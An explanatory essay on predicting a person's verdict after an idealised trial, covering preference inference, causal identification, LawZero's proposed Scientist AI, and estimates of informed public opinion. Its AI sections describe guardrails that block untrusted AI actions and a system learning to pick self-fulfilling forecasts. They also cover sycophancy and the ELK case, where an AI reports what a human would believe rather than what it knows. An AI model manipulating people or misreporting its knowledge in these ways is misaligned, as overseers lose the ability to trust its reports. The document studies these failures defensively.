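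The hypotheses differ about the trial. If Ana already knows what commuting is like, the house stays ahead by 1.4 units, and the chance that she writes "flat" is 0.2. If she underestimates it, the drive might turn out to be 3.6 units worse than she expected. The flat would then be ahead by 2.2 units, and the chance that she writes "flat" would be 0.9. With equal priors, the forecast is:

p(flat) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

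Neither hypothesis describes Ana as almost indifferent, although the average makes her sound that way. The family should consider the 0.2 and the 0.9 as well as the average, because a gap that large makes it worth finding out which hypothesis is true. They could ask Ana how long she thinks the drive takes at eight in the morning and compare her answer with traffic records.

They could also look at similar people who took the trial. Say there were six of them, and four chose the flat. A buyer who chose the flat is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times likelier under hypothesis 2, and a buyer who chose the house is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times likelier under hypothesis 1. If the buyers decided independently, their results together are 4.5⁴/8², or roughly six, times likelier if people like Ana underestimate commuting. That hypothesis now gets a weight of 6/7:

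p(flat) = 1/7 × 0.2 + 6/7 × 0.9 = 0.80

Applying these results to Ana requires a *transfer assumption*, that she is like the six buyers in whatever determines how the trial affects people. The calculation uses an extreme form of this assumption, in which either Ana and all six buyers underestimate commuting or none of them do. If the family thinks there is only an even chance that the buyers' results apply to Ana, the forecast falls to 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.68. If Ana spent ten years driving a delivery van, results from first-time commuters may be of little use for predicting her preference. Researchers have made estimates of this kind for real groups and individuals, and can sometimes check the transfer assumption.

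The figures of 0.2 and 0.9 came from correcting Ana's beliefs while keeping her values the same. Economists call a model *structural* if it infers the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour, and *reduced-form* if it only summarizes the behaviour. A structural model can predict behaviour in situations that have no precedent. For example, Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past records can't show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated what they would do under other taxes.

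Ana's family could use the same approach if nobody had ever tried living in both homes. But it would work only as far as her values stayed the same. A tax cut presumably doesn't change what people want from a car, whereas a month in a small flat might change what Ana wants from a home. To predict that, the family would need evidence about how living in a place changes what people want.

If Ana underestimates the burden of commuting, her present choices are also a poor guide to how much she minds it. Most methods for inferring preferences assume that people choose roughly optimally. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches somebody still learning to act well. They consider two settings. In one, the learner's average shortfall against a good fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, the learner's choices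 approach a softmax rule with correct values. For each setting, they either prove guarantees for particular inference methods or show that no guarantee is possible.

### When the records can answer the question

A quantity is *identified* if the data and the stated assumptions together determine its value. If it isn't, collecting more data of the same kind won't determine it.

Imagine that half of all buyers dread commuting. Of these, 90% arrange a trial, compared with 10% of the other buyers. After the trial, 90% of those who dreaded commuting choose the flat, and so do 40% of the rest. In the records, 85% of the people who took the trial would have chosen the flat. But if somebody put every buyer through the trial, only 65% would choose it. The first figure is P(V = flat | R = B) and the second is P(V = flat | do(R = B)).

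A forecaster can recover the 65% if the records show who dreaded commuting beforehand, assuming nothing else influences both who takes the trial and what they choose. The forecaster weights the figure for each group, those who dreaded commuting and those who didn't, by that group's share of all buyers. For Ana, the forecaster uses the figure for her own group.

If the records don't show which buyers dread commuting, the forecaster knows only that half of the buyers took the trial and that 85% of those, or 42.5% of all buyers, chose the flat. If the other half had taken it, they might all have chosen the house, or all the flat. The share of all buyers who would choose the flat after a trial could therefore be anywhere from 42.5% to 92.5%, and more records of the same kind would not narrow that range. Assigning the trial by lottery would narrow it, because the winners would dread commuting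 about as often as everyone else.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems. It uses *structural causal models*, in which each variable is a function of other variables and some hidden factors. An intervention replaces one of those functions with a fixed value. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem implies that data collected without interventions cannot alone establish how someone would behave under an intervention.

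Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work for ordinary patients. Somebody wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. They construct two models that both match all the results from ordinary patients. With blood pressure fixed, the average score is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0 in one model, and 0.4 and 0.8 in the other. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict which treatment it would pick. But the observer can infer from the data that the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage lies between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without data it could be anything from −1 to 1.

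Comparing procedures is harder still, because nobody can observe the same person's verdict after the fact sheet alone and after the trial alone. If Ana reads the fact sheet first, the trial becomes a different procedure, and the order may affect her verdict. Suppose a lottery shows that 50% of buyers would choose the flat after the fact sheet and 70% after the trial. The two procedures could lead to different verdicts for as few as 20% of buyers, if the trial moves some people to the flat and nobody to the house. They could also lead to different verdicts for as many as 80%, if the trial moves 50% to the flat and 30% to the house. The choice between these procedures matters for Ana only if her own two verdicts differ, and the lottery leaves that very uncertain.

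*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) discusses the general form of this problem. One remedy is to judge each policy by its worst case among all the possibilities the data allow. This is always possible, but it can be too cautious and may not yield a recommendation.

### Why behaviour does not reveal a person's goals

An observer who could predict everything Ana would do might still not know what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a result about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the observer already knows the person's *policy*, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. They then ask how to split the policy into a *reward function*, R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes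 all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit the policy if p(R) = π.

Their theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with a love of space, a love of short commutes or any other preference, given a suitable planner. An AI that guesses her reward function and maximizes it could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

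The obvious remedy is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find that some absurd pairs are very simple:

- The person wants nothing and follows π anyway.
- The person wants only to do what π prescribes, and does it.
- The person wants to avoid what π prescribes, but always picks the action they want least.

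Each of these needs little more than a description of π. Any pair that fits has to determine π, so no such pair can be much shorter. Reversing both parts of a sensible pair gives another that fits. If Ana loves space and is fairly good at getting it, her behaviour equally fits an Ana who hates space and is fairly good at getting what she hates, and the second description is about as long as the first.

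Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to specify the size of this bias and why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they support informally but don't prove.

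One objection to the conjecture is that an absurd pair containing π still needs a description of π, and the shortest description might itself use Ana's real goals and biases. Similarly, the laws of planetary motion describe the planets' positions more briefly than a long list would. One can also split the history of the universe into trivial laws and a complete list of events, but few people would conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. This objection is reasonable against the claim that sensible pairs are more complex. It does less to rule out the reversed pair, because its description and the sensible pair's differ by only a few symbols, and the choice of programming language may decide which is shorter.

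Two theories of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still lead an AI that maximizes those preferences to do very different things. This is an important difference from physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either the angel theory or general relativity and get the same results. A reader's comment on the post gives two examples of theories about preferences. One holds that people who drink a lot of coffee don't really want it, and drink it because of some limitation. The other holds that people really want heroin, since they would seek it out after trying it, and that not trying it is a mistake. Each theory can fit all of the behaviour if combined with a suitable account of human irrationality.

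People infer one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people can't have learned these from observation alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers already know or can label the reward. This could show how people turn goals into actions, but someone still has to supply the labels and assume that people pursue other goals in a similar way.

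Looking inside the decision process might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls, which means she matches his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his cards are better. Her call fits both explanations. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could show whether she calls because she expects to win or because she expects to lose. To do the same with a human Alice, an observer would have to know what her brain states represent.

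### What the theorem means for a verdict

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still allows a forecast of what Ana would write on the card. Her policy covers every situation, including the last evening of a two-month trial, so every pair that fits the policy predicts the same card. If the verdict is simply what she would write, the family doesn't need to choose between the pairs.

In Bengio and colleagues' system, "Red is the best color" is not a valid statement because it doesn't describe a definite property of the world, but "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" is valid. However, they class people's thoughts, beliefs and intentions as unobservable, whereas "Ana wrote 'flat'" describes something a witness could see.

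A real forecaster doesn't know Ana's whole policy, so they are uncertain what she would write on the card. The forecast depends on whether she knows what commuting is like or underestimates it, so running the trial would provide evidence about which is true. But no trial could distinguish an Ana who loves space from a reversed Ana who hates it and pursues what she hates, because both would write the same thing after every procedure.

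The theorem becomes relevant again if the family treats the card as showing what Ana really values. Suppose she writes "flat" after a month of driving through roadworks. The drive may have corrected a mistake about what commuting is like, or she may have valued the space more all along and exhaustion distorted her judgment on the last evening. Both explanations fit her choosing the house before the trial and the flat after it, so her behaviour alone doesn't settle which choice was the mistake.

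Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar problem with advertising, where they want to distinguish adverts that inform people from adverts that manipulate them. They propose that an AI overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour scores poorly on their own reward function. Somebody must decide what that reward function is before applying this test. An observer could instead say that the advert led people to buy exactly what they wanted, and this would fit the sales figures just as well.

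The family could avoid the question of what Ana valued all along by agreeing to do whatever she writes on the card, but that agreement would itself be a normative choice.

### Three sources of uncertainty

A forecast of 0.80 can be uncertain for several reasons, and more evidence about people would reduce only one of them.

Yudkowsky's measure of spread combines two of these sources, ignorance and chance. Here, *ignorance of the person* is the family's uncertainty about whether Ana underestimates commuting.

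*Chance in the process* remains even if it is certain that she underestimates commuting. There is still a one in ten chance that she writes "house", perhaps because the flat's neighbours hold a party on the last night. In a structural causal model, all the hidden factors together determine the verdict exactly, so what counts as chance depends on which factors the forecaster could hope to know.

Variance can separate these two sources. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p it equals p(1 − p), which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 0.25 when the odds are even. The total is the variance that remains within each hypothesis, on average, plus the variance due to the difference between the hypotheses:

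| Forecast for the flat | Total variance | From ignorance of Ana | From chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, before the other buyers' results | 0.2475 | 0.1225 | 0.125 |
| 0.80, after the other buyers' results | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.90, if Ana certainly underestimates commuting | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The chance column also falls, because the evidence makes hypothesis 2 more likely and the result is more predictable under hypothesis 2 than under hypothesis 1. The evidence does not make the trial itself less random. Once the family is certain of hypothesis 2, further study of Ana does not change the 0.09.

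*Vagueness in the procedure* arises when the instructions leave a setting open, such as the starting date in the original version of procedure B. Suppose the family has learned everything it can about Ana, and her chance of choosing the flat is 0.95 if she does the driving in January and 0.60 if she does it in June. No further fact about Ana makes either number the true forecast for "a month in each home". The family could average the two, but it would have to choose the weights on some basis other than evidence about her.

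If her relatives are going to arrange a trial, a forecaster can predict which month they will pick and use that. If the trial is hypothetical, the forecaster can only report both numbers or ask the family to specify the month. Specifying more detail, such as January with average traffic and no roadworks, also removes some of the luck, but somebody then has to decide that a verdict formed in average traffic is the one that matters.

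## What Scientist AI and language models would be predicting

Ana's family compared two hypotheses about her by hand. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, wants to build an AI system, called Scientist AI, that does this kind of calculation for almost anything people can describe in words. The system doesn't exist yet. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues published requirements for it and some proofs but left parts of the design open, including the software that would prepare the training data.

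### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI assigns probabilities to statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Before training, a program sorts all the data into two kinds. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record of the form "someone claimed x" with the source and date.

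*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains the purpose of this with an example in which the internet fills up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would become more likely to repeat the claim, whereas Scientist AI would just learn more about the people who make the claim.

Even with sorted data, a system could learn only to predict what people say. So for every record that someone claimed x, the system must consider "x is true" as a possible explanation. If Ana writes "I love driving" on a forum, she may have written it because it's true, or because she wanted to impress a car club. This gives the system practice at judging plain statements of fact, even on subjects where almost all the data consists of claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will feature heavily in the best explanations, since one fact can explain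 what many people say, but they note that this assumption needs testing.

The target of training is the posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, D_n is a fixed dataset of n observations, and P_0 is a prior over causal models that might favor those with short descriptions. The training penalty is zero only if the system's answers match this posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, meaning that they depend on the prior and the data, not on the effects they will have. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data is thin or misleading.

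### Three questions about Ana

| Question | Does it have a determinate truth value? |
|---|---|
| Would Ana choose the flat after a month in each home? | Yes, if the instructions are complete. If chance affects the result, the probability is still determinate. |
| What would Ana want after ideal reflection? | Not until somebody specifies the procedure. |
| Should Ana's verdict after the trial count? | Philosophers disagree, and the design doesn't settle it. |

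Scientist AI is meant to answer questions like the first one. If the trial goes ahead, a witness can read the card. If it never takes place, the answer has to come from an intervention in a causal model. Bengio and colleagues require the system to answer questions about one kind of intervention, the release of one of its own predictions, and leave a full formal treatment of interventions for later. But they use structural causal models, which have a standard way of representing interventions, so representing Ana's move into a flat shouldn't need a fundamentally different theory.

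If chance plays a part in the trial, some people may doubt that there is a fact about which word Ana would have written. An observer can instead ask whether the posterior probability of "flat" is between 0.75 and 0.85. The prior and the data determine that probability, so this question has a yes-or-no answer even if nobody can say what she would have written.

The phrase "ideal reflection" in the second question doesn't specify any of the procedure's settings. Scientist AI is supposed to remain uncertain about which reading of ambiguous wording is correct. Suppose it considers it equally likely that the phrase means Ana reads the fact sheet or that she does the trial. If her chance of choosing the flat is 0.2 after the fact sheet and 0.8 after the trial, Scientist AI averages the two and answers 0.5.

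The equal weights in that calculation are estimates of what the questioner meant. They make sense if the questioner had a particular procedure in mind and forgot to mention it. If the questioner meant "whichever procedure is best", the system would first need an answer to a normative question similar to the third one in the table.

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that anyone who sorts data into facts and claims has to take sides on whether moral statements can be true or false. Some philosophers think they can, while *non-cognitivists* think they can't, for example because moral statements express attitudes. Bengio and colleagues reply that the data would only record that a particular person said "torture is wrong", and both camps agree that the person either said it or didn't. They claim accuracy only for statements with a determinate truth value. If moral statements do have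 truth values, they say, Scientist AI isn't guaranteed to reach the moral truth, just as human scientists aren't.

This reply deals with the records, but somebody could still ask the system directly whether Ana's verdict should count. The system could reject the question as invalid, as it is designed to do with "Red is the best color". Or it could accept the question and treat "Ana's verdict should count" as a possible explanation of why, for example, her sister said so. By Bayes' rule, the sister's remark raises the probability of that claim only if she was more likely to make the remark if the claim is true than if it is false. If her upbringing and her affection for Ana fully explain the remark, she would have made it either way, and the probability stays at its prior value, no matter how many other people make similar remarks.

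Someone who believes that people can perceive moral truths would expect the remark to be evidence. That belief concerns how moral truths affect what people say, and records of what people said fit it and its denial equally well, so Scientist AI would have to rely on its prior to choose between them. Without any such assumption, it could predict whether Ana's relatives would agree, after a week of discussion, that her verdict should count. But that would be a prediction of another counterfactual verdict, this time the relatives'.

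Most people might not be able to ask even the first question. Fornasiere and colleagues think a safe public version may need only two restrictions, that users ask only about facts and that they not ask how agents would behave. The second restriction should stop people from asking, for example, how an expert chemist would make LSD. It would also stop Ana's family from asking what she would write on the card, because she is an agent and writing is behaviour. They could still use the public version to help write Ana's fact sheet, by asking how long the drive takes at eight in the morning, but not to predict how she would react to it.

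### When the forecast changes the verdict

Suppose that Ana's trial starts on Monday and she asks for the forecast beforehand. If she hears that she will probably choose the flat, she warms to the idea and her chance of choosing it is 0.8. If she hears that she probably won't, her chance is 0.3. Both 0.8 and 0.3 are then accurate forecasts, provided that she hears them. Each satisfies the condition

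q = P(V = flat | do(R = B), do(forecast = q))

A system trained on the success of its released forecasts might learn to pick forecasts that made people easier to predict. LawZero wants to prevent this with what it calls *consequence invariance*. The system trains on a fixed dataset, and its training doesn't reward it for what happens after it releases an answer. If several forecasts would be accurate, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

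Bengio and colleagues would allow a rule for choosing the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing the one that expresses the most uncertainty about the future. In Ana's case that would be 0.3, since it is closer to even odds. This rule would make Ana much more likely to end up in the house, although it looks neutral. Whoever picks the rule therefore has some influence over where she lives, even though every forecast the system releases is accurate.

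### The guardrail

LawZero wants to use Scientist AI to check what other AI systems do. Before an untrusted system acts, a *guardrail* estimates how likely the action is to cause a specified harm, H, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The July paper works out the details for the act of releasing a prediction. If p₁ is the probability of H after the release and p₀ is the probability if the system withholds the prediction, the added risk is

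ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

or zero if that number is negative. For example, if a release raises the probability of H from 1% to 3%, the added risk is about 1.1. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the prediction, and one with a threshold of 1.5 would release it. Many small risks could also add up, so Bengio and colleagues set a second limit on the added risk over the whole deployment.

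People have to choose H and the acceptable levels of risk. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a normative decision that humans should make. They say a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimization would arguably already solve the alignment problem, but they think a guardrail can manage with a less perfect one because it only uses H to block things. Bengio (2025), answering an audience question about human values at the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, said that right and wrong should be a social choice, hopefully a democratic one.

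Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed an earlier version of the idea, in which the AI would consider every plausible interpretation of "harm". A democratic process, or a document like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, could first clarify which kind of harm people care about. The AI would then reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicted that it would cause major harm.

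This is sensible when the harm is a catastrophe and doing nothing is safe. It works less well for Ana. Suppose an AI agent can sign a contract for her, and its designers define H as "Ana ends up in the wrong home". There is a 60% chance that they mean a home other than the one she wants today, which is the house. There is a 40% chance that they mean a home other than the one she would choose after the trial, which is the flat with probability 0.8. The probability of harm is then:

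- for the house: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- for the flat: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

A guardrail that blocked anything above 0.1 would block both contracts. If Ana has to leave her present home on Friday, having neither contract could be worse for her than having either one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs separate analysis when doing nothing is risky. The designers could avoid the problem by rewriting H to specify one of the two readings, but they would then be deciding whether Ana's present want or her later verdict has authority.

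### Safety specifications and assistance games

Other designs require a similar decision in a different place. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Bengio and Russell, describes systems with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or another certificate that people can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

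Suppose the specification for Ana's agent requires a chance of at most 25% that she would reject the home after the two-month trial. With the forecasts above, that chance is 20% for the flat and 80% for the house, so the agent may only sign for the flat. If the specification uses the fact sheet instead of the trial, the numbers swap and the agent may only sign for the house. The world model and the verifier are the same in both cases and both proofs are correct, so the value judgment is in the choice of specification.

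In an *assistance game*, the mathematical version of Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible*, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. The designers don't need a list of harms, but they must assume some link between behaviour and reward, such as the softmax rule, for the machine to learn the function from what the person does.

Suppose Ana calls her AI assistant on the tenth evening of commuting and tells it to cancel the house. The assistant is considering two hypotheses: that she values the house more by 1.4 units, or that she values the flat more by 2.2 units. If it assumes that tired people choose fairly well (σ = 1), her call is 4.5 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so the assistant would learn a lot from it. If it assumes that tired people choose almost at random (σ = 10), her call is only about 1.2 times as likely, so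 the assistant would learn almost nothing.

Facts about how fatigue affects people could help designers choose between these assumptions. But as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows, behaviour alone cannot establish what counts as a mistake. If the designers treat Ana's call as a lapse, they let her rested judgment override her tired one. The designers' choice can be hard to notice in an assistance game, because it appears in the model as a number describing how people choose.

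### Asking a language model

A simpler idea is to tell a very capable language model, in plain English, to do what the user would have wanted after thinking about it carefully. The user doesn't have to define harm or write a reward function. Supporters hope that a more capable model would understand the instruction better.

Critics in online discussions of this idea reply that it confuses two kinds of prediction. A *base model*, which has had no further training as an assistant, predicts what text is likely to come next, so after such an instruction it produces the sort of text that tends to follow instructions like that. This can work well if most of what people write on a subject is correct. A prompt for a proof that there are infinitely many primes will probably produce one, because such proofs are common and seldom wrong. But nobody has yet been able to write blueprints for a working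 fusion power plant. Existing documents that claim to be such blueprints are fiction or mistaken, so a better text predictor, when prompted for them, would produce more convincing fiction.

Long, idealized reflection is more like the fusion plant, because nobody has thought about their values for a thousand years and recorded their conclusions. People have written stories, philosophical essays and guesses about what such a person would conclude, and a base model can continue any of these.

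Text can be misleading even about ordinary experiences. Suppose 100 people try living in both a house and a flat, and 60 of them choose the flat. Of those 60, 30 write an article about their choice, while only 5 of the 40 who choose the house write one. The flat is then the choice in 30 of the 35 articles, or about 86%. A perfect predictor of such articles would give the flat a probability of about 0.86, although only 60% of the people chose it.

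Text predictors can still learn a lot about the world, because such knowledge often helps them predict what people write. A model might have learned that people who love small flats write more articles, and could correct for this when answering a question about Ana. The objection is that training for text prediction doesn't reward the model for making that correction when it wouldn't appear in the text.

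Most people use models that have been further trained to be helpful, often based on human ratings. This training changes what the model is optimized for, but the new target isn't necessarily Ana's real verdict. Bengio and colleagues point out that such training rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them, and cite sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. If Ana clearly hopes for the house, a sycophantic model may tell her that she would still want it after careful thought. A language model's forecasts may still be good, and researchers can measure their accuracy wherever people's real answers are available.

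Scientist AI is supposed to keep the two kinds of prediction apart. "Ana writes 'flat' on the card" and "Ana says that she would write 'flat'" are different statements, each with its own probability. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system could also recover an ordinary language model's predictions, since sorting the data adds information and removes none. They propose testing a finished system with pairs of questions about such statements, to check that it doesn't confuse a claim with the fact behind it.

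### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even a system with an excellent world model may not report what it has learned. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), often shortened to ELK. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI's internal model may represent the theft, but people watching the video see nothing wrong.

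Suppose the designers train the AI to answer questions, using cases where they already know the answers. It could learn to report what its own model represents, or what a human would believe after watching the video. Both strategies give the same answers in every case the designers can check, so the designers can't tell from the training which one the AI has learned. The strategies give different answers in cases like the theft, where the human would be wrong.

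The same thing could happen with Ana's verdict. A world model might predict that she writes "flat" because her brother is standing over her. If the family asks whether she would decide freely, a system that reports its own model would answer no, while one that reports what a human would think after seeing only the card would answer yes. If the family got the second answer, they would treat the result of her brother's pressure as her considered judgment.

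LawZero's answer is to have Scientist AI use ordinary sentences for what it infers as well as what it observes, so the family can ask about "Ana decided freely" instead of "an observer would say that Ana decided freely". The system can also list the statements behind a prediction. It assigns each one a probability and calculates its answer from them, so training should penalize reasons that sound good but don't support the conclusion.

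Bengio doesn't claim that this solves ELK in full. In the worst case, he says, the system answers "unknown" to questions it could have answered. But with enough data and computing power, people should be able to trust it when it confidently answers "true" or "false". He considers this sufficient for safety, because a guardrail can block any action the system is unsure about.

With their parameter ρ set to 0.1, the failure Bengio and colleagues most want to avoid occurs when the system gives a statement a probability above 0.95 although the true posterior is below 0.9, or a probability below 0.05 although the true posterior is above 0.1. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming that the system's answers converge to the posterior for nearly all the questions it will face. Most of a sceptic's doubts would be about that assumption. The proof also allows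 for occasional overconfident answers, and the posterior itself may be wrong about the world.

Bengio and colleagues leave two further problems partly open. The system may contain internal representations that it cannot put into words, and these could affect its answers without appearing in its explanations. The words it uses could also drift from their usual meanings. When an audience member asked which part of the research might prove hardest, Bengio named this second problem. He suggested testing whether Scientist AI's terms mean the same as they do for a normal language model. Such a test could catch a serious change in meaning, but it would be less reassuring for a phrase like "decided freely". The normal model also learned that phrase from what people say about one another's decisions, and those people may have seen only the card.

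## Estimates of what better-informed groups would want

For decades, political scientists have estimated what the public would think of a policy or a candidate if everyone knew more about politics. These estimates are usually for whole electorates, not for one person like Ana. Althaus (2003), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, quotes political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who describes people's interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". For Mansbridge, perfect information includes what people would learn by living out the consequences of each choice before making it. Ana's month in each home is a small version of this.

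Nobody can inform a whole country about an issue and then measure what it wants, so researchers either compare people who already know different amounts or teach a random sample about an issue and then ask for their opinions again.

### Raising everyone's quiz score

In a 1996 study of US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, Larry Bartels compared well-informed and less-informed voters with similar characteristics to estimate how each person would have voted if "fully informed". He describes the study in *The Irrational Electorate*, in The Wilson Quarterly. He concluded that uninformed voters don't vote as if they were informed, and that their errors don't simply cancel out across the electorate. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) applied the idea to policy opinions, using large US surveys from 1988 and 1992.

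Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, explains how the method works:

1. Ask people what they think about a policy, and record characteristics such as their age, income, religion and party.
2. Give them a quiz on politics, with questions such as who holds a certain office or which party controls Congress.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts a person's opinion from their quiz score and characteristics.
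4. For each person, raise the score to the maximum, leave everything else as it is, and calculate a new prediction.
5. Average the new predictions.

A typical model looks like this:

ln[p_i / (1 − p_i)] = α + βk_i + γ·x_i + δ·(k_i × x_i)

Here p_i is the probability that person i supports the policy, k_i is their quiz score on a scale from 0 to 1, and x_i lists their characteristics. The survey data determine α, β, γ and δ. The last term, called an interaction, lets knowledge affect different groups differently. For instance, the blog post *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* suggests that knowledge might make rich people more favourable to markets and poor people more favourable to government. With N people in the survey, the estimate of informed support is:

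informed support = (1/N) × Σ_i p_i(k = 1, x_i)

Suppose Ana's town is considering a charge for driving into the centre. Half the residents commute by car. For simplicity, everyone gets either full marks on the quiz or none.

| | Share with full marks | Support among those with no marks | Support among those with full marks | Support in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car commuters | 20% | 20% | 40% | 24% |
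| Other residents | 80% | 60% | 50% | 52% |

At present 38% of the town supports the charge. The model predicts that if everyone had full marks, support would be 40% among commuters and 50% among the others, or 45% overall. Polling only the people who already have full marks would give 48%, because few of them are commuters. The model avoids this mistake by weighting each group by its real share of the town.

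Uninformed commuters become more likely to support the charge and uninformed non-commuters become less likely to, so some of the changes cancel out. The average resident's probability of supporting it changes by 9 percentage points, but the town's overall support changes by only 7.

The same thing happens in real surveys. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus found an average change of 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. For example, fully informed opinion was more dovish on foreign policy and less conservative on the environment, but more conservative on moral questions. Changes of a few points can matter when opinion is closely divided. Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to 2,194 participants in the British Election Study's 2017 survey, using six knowledge questions. Support for remaining in the European Union in the 2016 referendum rose from 49.4% to 54.5%.

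Ahlstrom-Vij thinks democracies should consider letting figures like the second one decide elections. Everyone would still vote, but a model would use the votes to estimate what people would have chosen if informed, and these idealized preferences would have legal force.

### What the quiz can't show

The calculation treats the difference between better-informed and less-informed respondents as the effect of learning more. The two may not be the same, because knowledge was not randomly assigned. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* points out that people who know a lot about reptiles buy more reptiles, probably because they already liked them.

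Something similar could have happened in Ana's town, where the well-informed commuters may include cycling campaigners who already supported the charge and learned the facts to argue for it. If so, teaching the same facts to other commuters might leave their support at 20%. Informed support in the town would then be 37%, slightly below its present level, instead of 45%. Both figures are consistent with the same survey, so here too the data alone do not identify informed support. According to the blog post, this is less of a problem in politics than in shopping, since few people study international trade for fun. However, people who follow politics closely often do so because they care about one side.

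Researchers try to deal with this by comparing people who are alike in other ways, so they must choose what to hold constant. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a model with no personal characteristics would give everyone the average effect of information and show little about what any particular person would think. A model that held all of a person's attitudes constant would rule out any change from the start. He therefore keeps demographic facts, party and religion fixed but lets authoritarian attitudes vary, because learning about politics early in life might affect whether they develop.

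By that reasoning, party should arguably vary too, since learning more about politics could lead someone to change party. Ahlstrom-Vij holds party fixed because he considers it a central part of a person's political self. Evidence could show whether knowledge changes people's party loyalties. But if it does, researchers still have to decide whether to let the informed version of a lifelong Conservative leave the party, and the estimate can depend on that decision.

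The quiz is also an imperfect measure of relevant knowledge, since someone can know who the Speaker of the House is without knowing what a tariff does. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people who can answer such questions usually know many other things about politics, and that scores on even five-question quizzes agree fairly well with interviewers' impressions of how informed people are. He also notes that the estimated effects are largest for groups that researchers would expect to be less informed, such as people who didn't finish high school. This last point is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model moves low scorers furthest and so tends to produce larger effects for any group that does badly on the quiz.

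Even if the quiz accurately identifies well-informed people, it leaves the idealization procedure vague. Memorizing the answers would raise someone's score without changing their views on much. The model is supposed to describe what would happen if a person learned what high scorers usually know, but nobody has specified what that is or how the person would learn it. The quiz also leaves out some kinds of knowledge. A critic might say that a person who has gone hungry knows something about welfare policy that the quiz doesn't test. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that the model preserves such knowledge by holding income and similar characteristics constant. That keeps what poor respondents know from experience, but Mansbridge's definition would require rich respondents to have this knowledge too, and the model doesn't give it to them.

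### How a deliberative poll works

A *deliberative poll* puts an idealization procedure into practice with a few hundred people. James Fishkin developed the method, and *Considered Opinions* describes its goal as narrowing the gap between actual and well-informed public opinion. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, explains the usual design. The organizers draw a random sample of the public, ask each person's opinion in an anonymous questionnaire, and send everyone briefing materials that present the main arguments on each side. The participants then meet, in person or online, usually for a few days. They alternate between discussions in randomly assigned small groups, each with a moderator, and sessions where they question panels of experts. At the end, everyone fills in the questionnaire again.

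The participants don't have to agree or reach a decision. The organizers discourage them from taking votes or announcing which policy they prefer, so that nobody feels pressure to join a majority.

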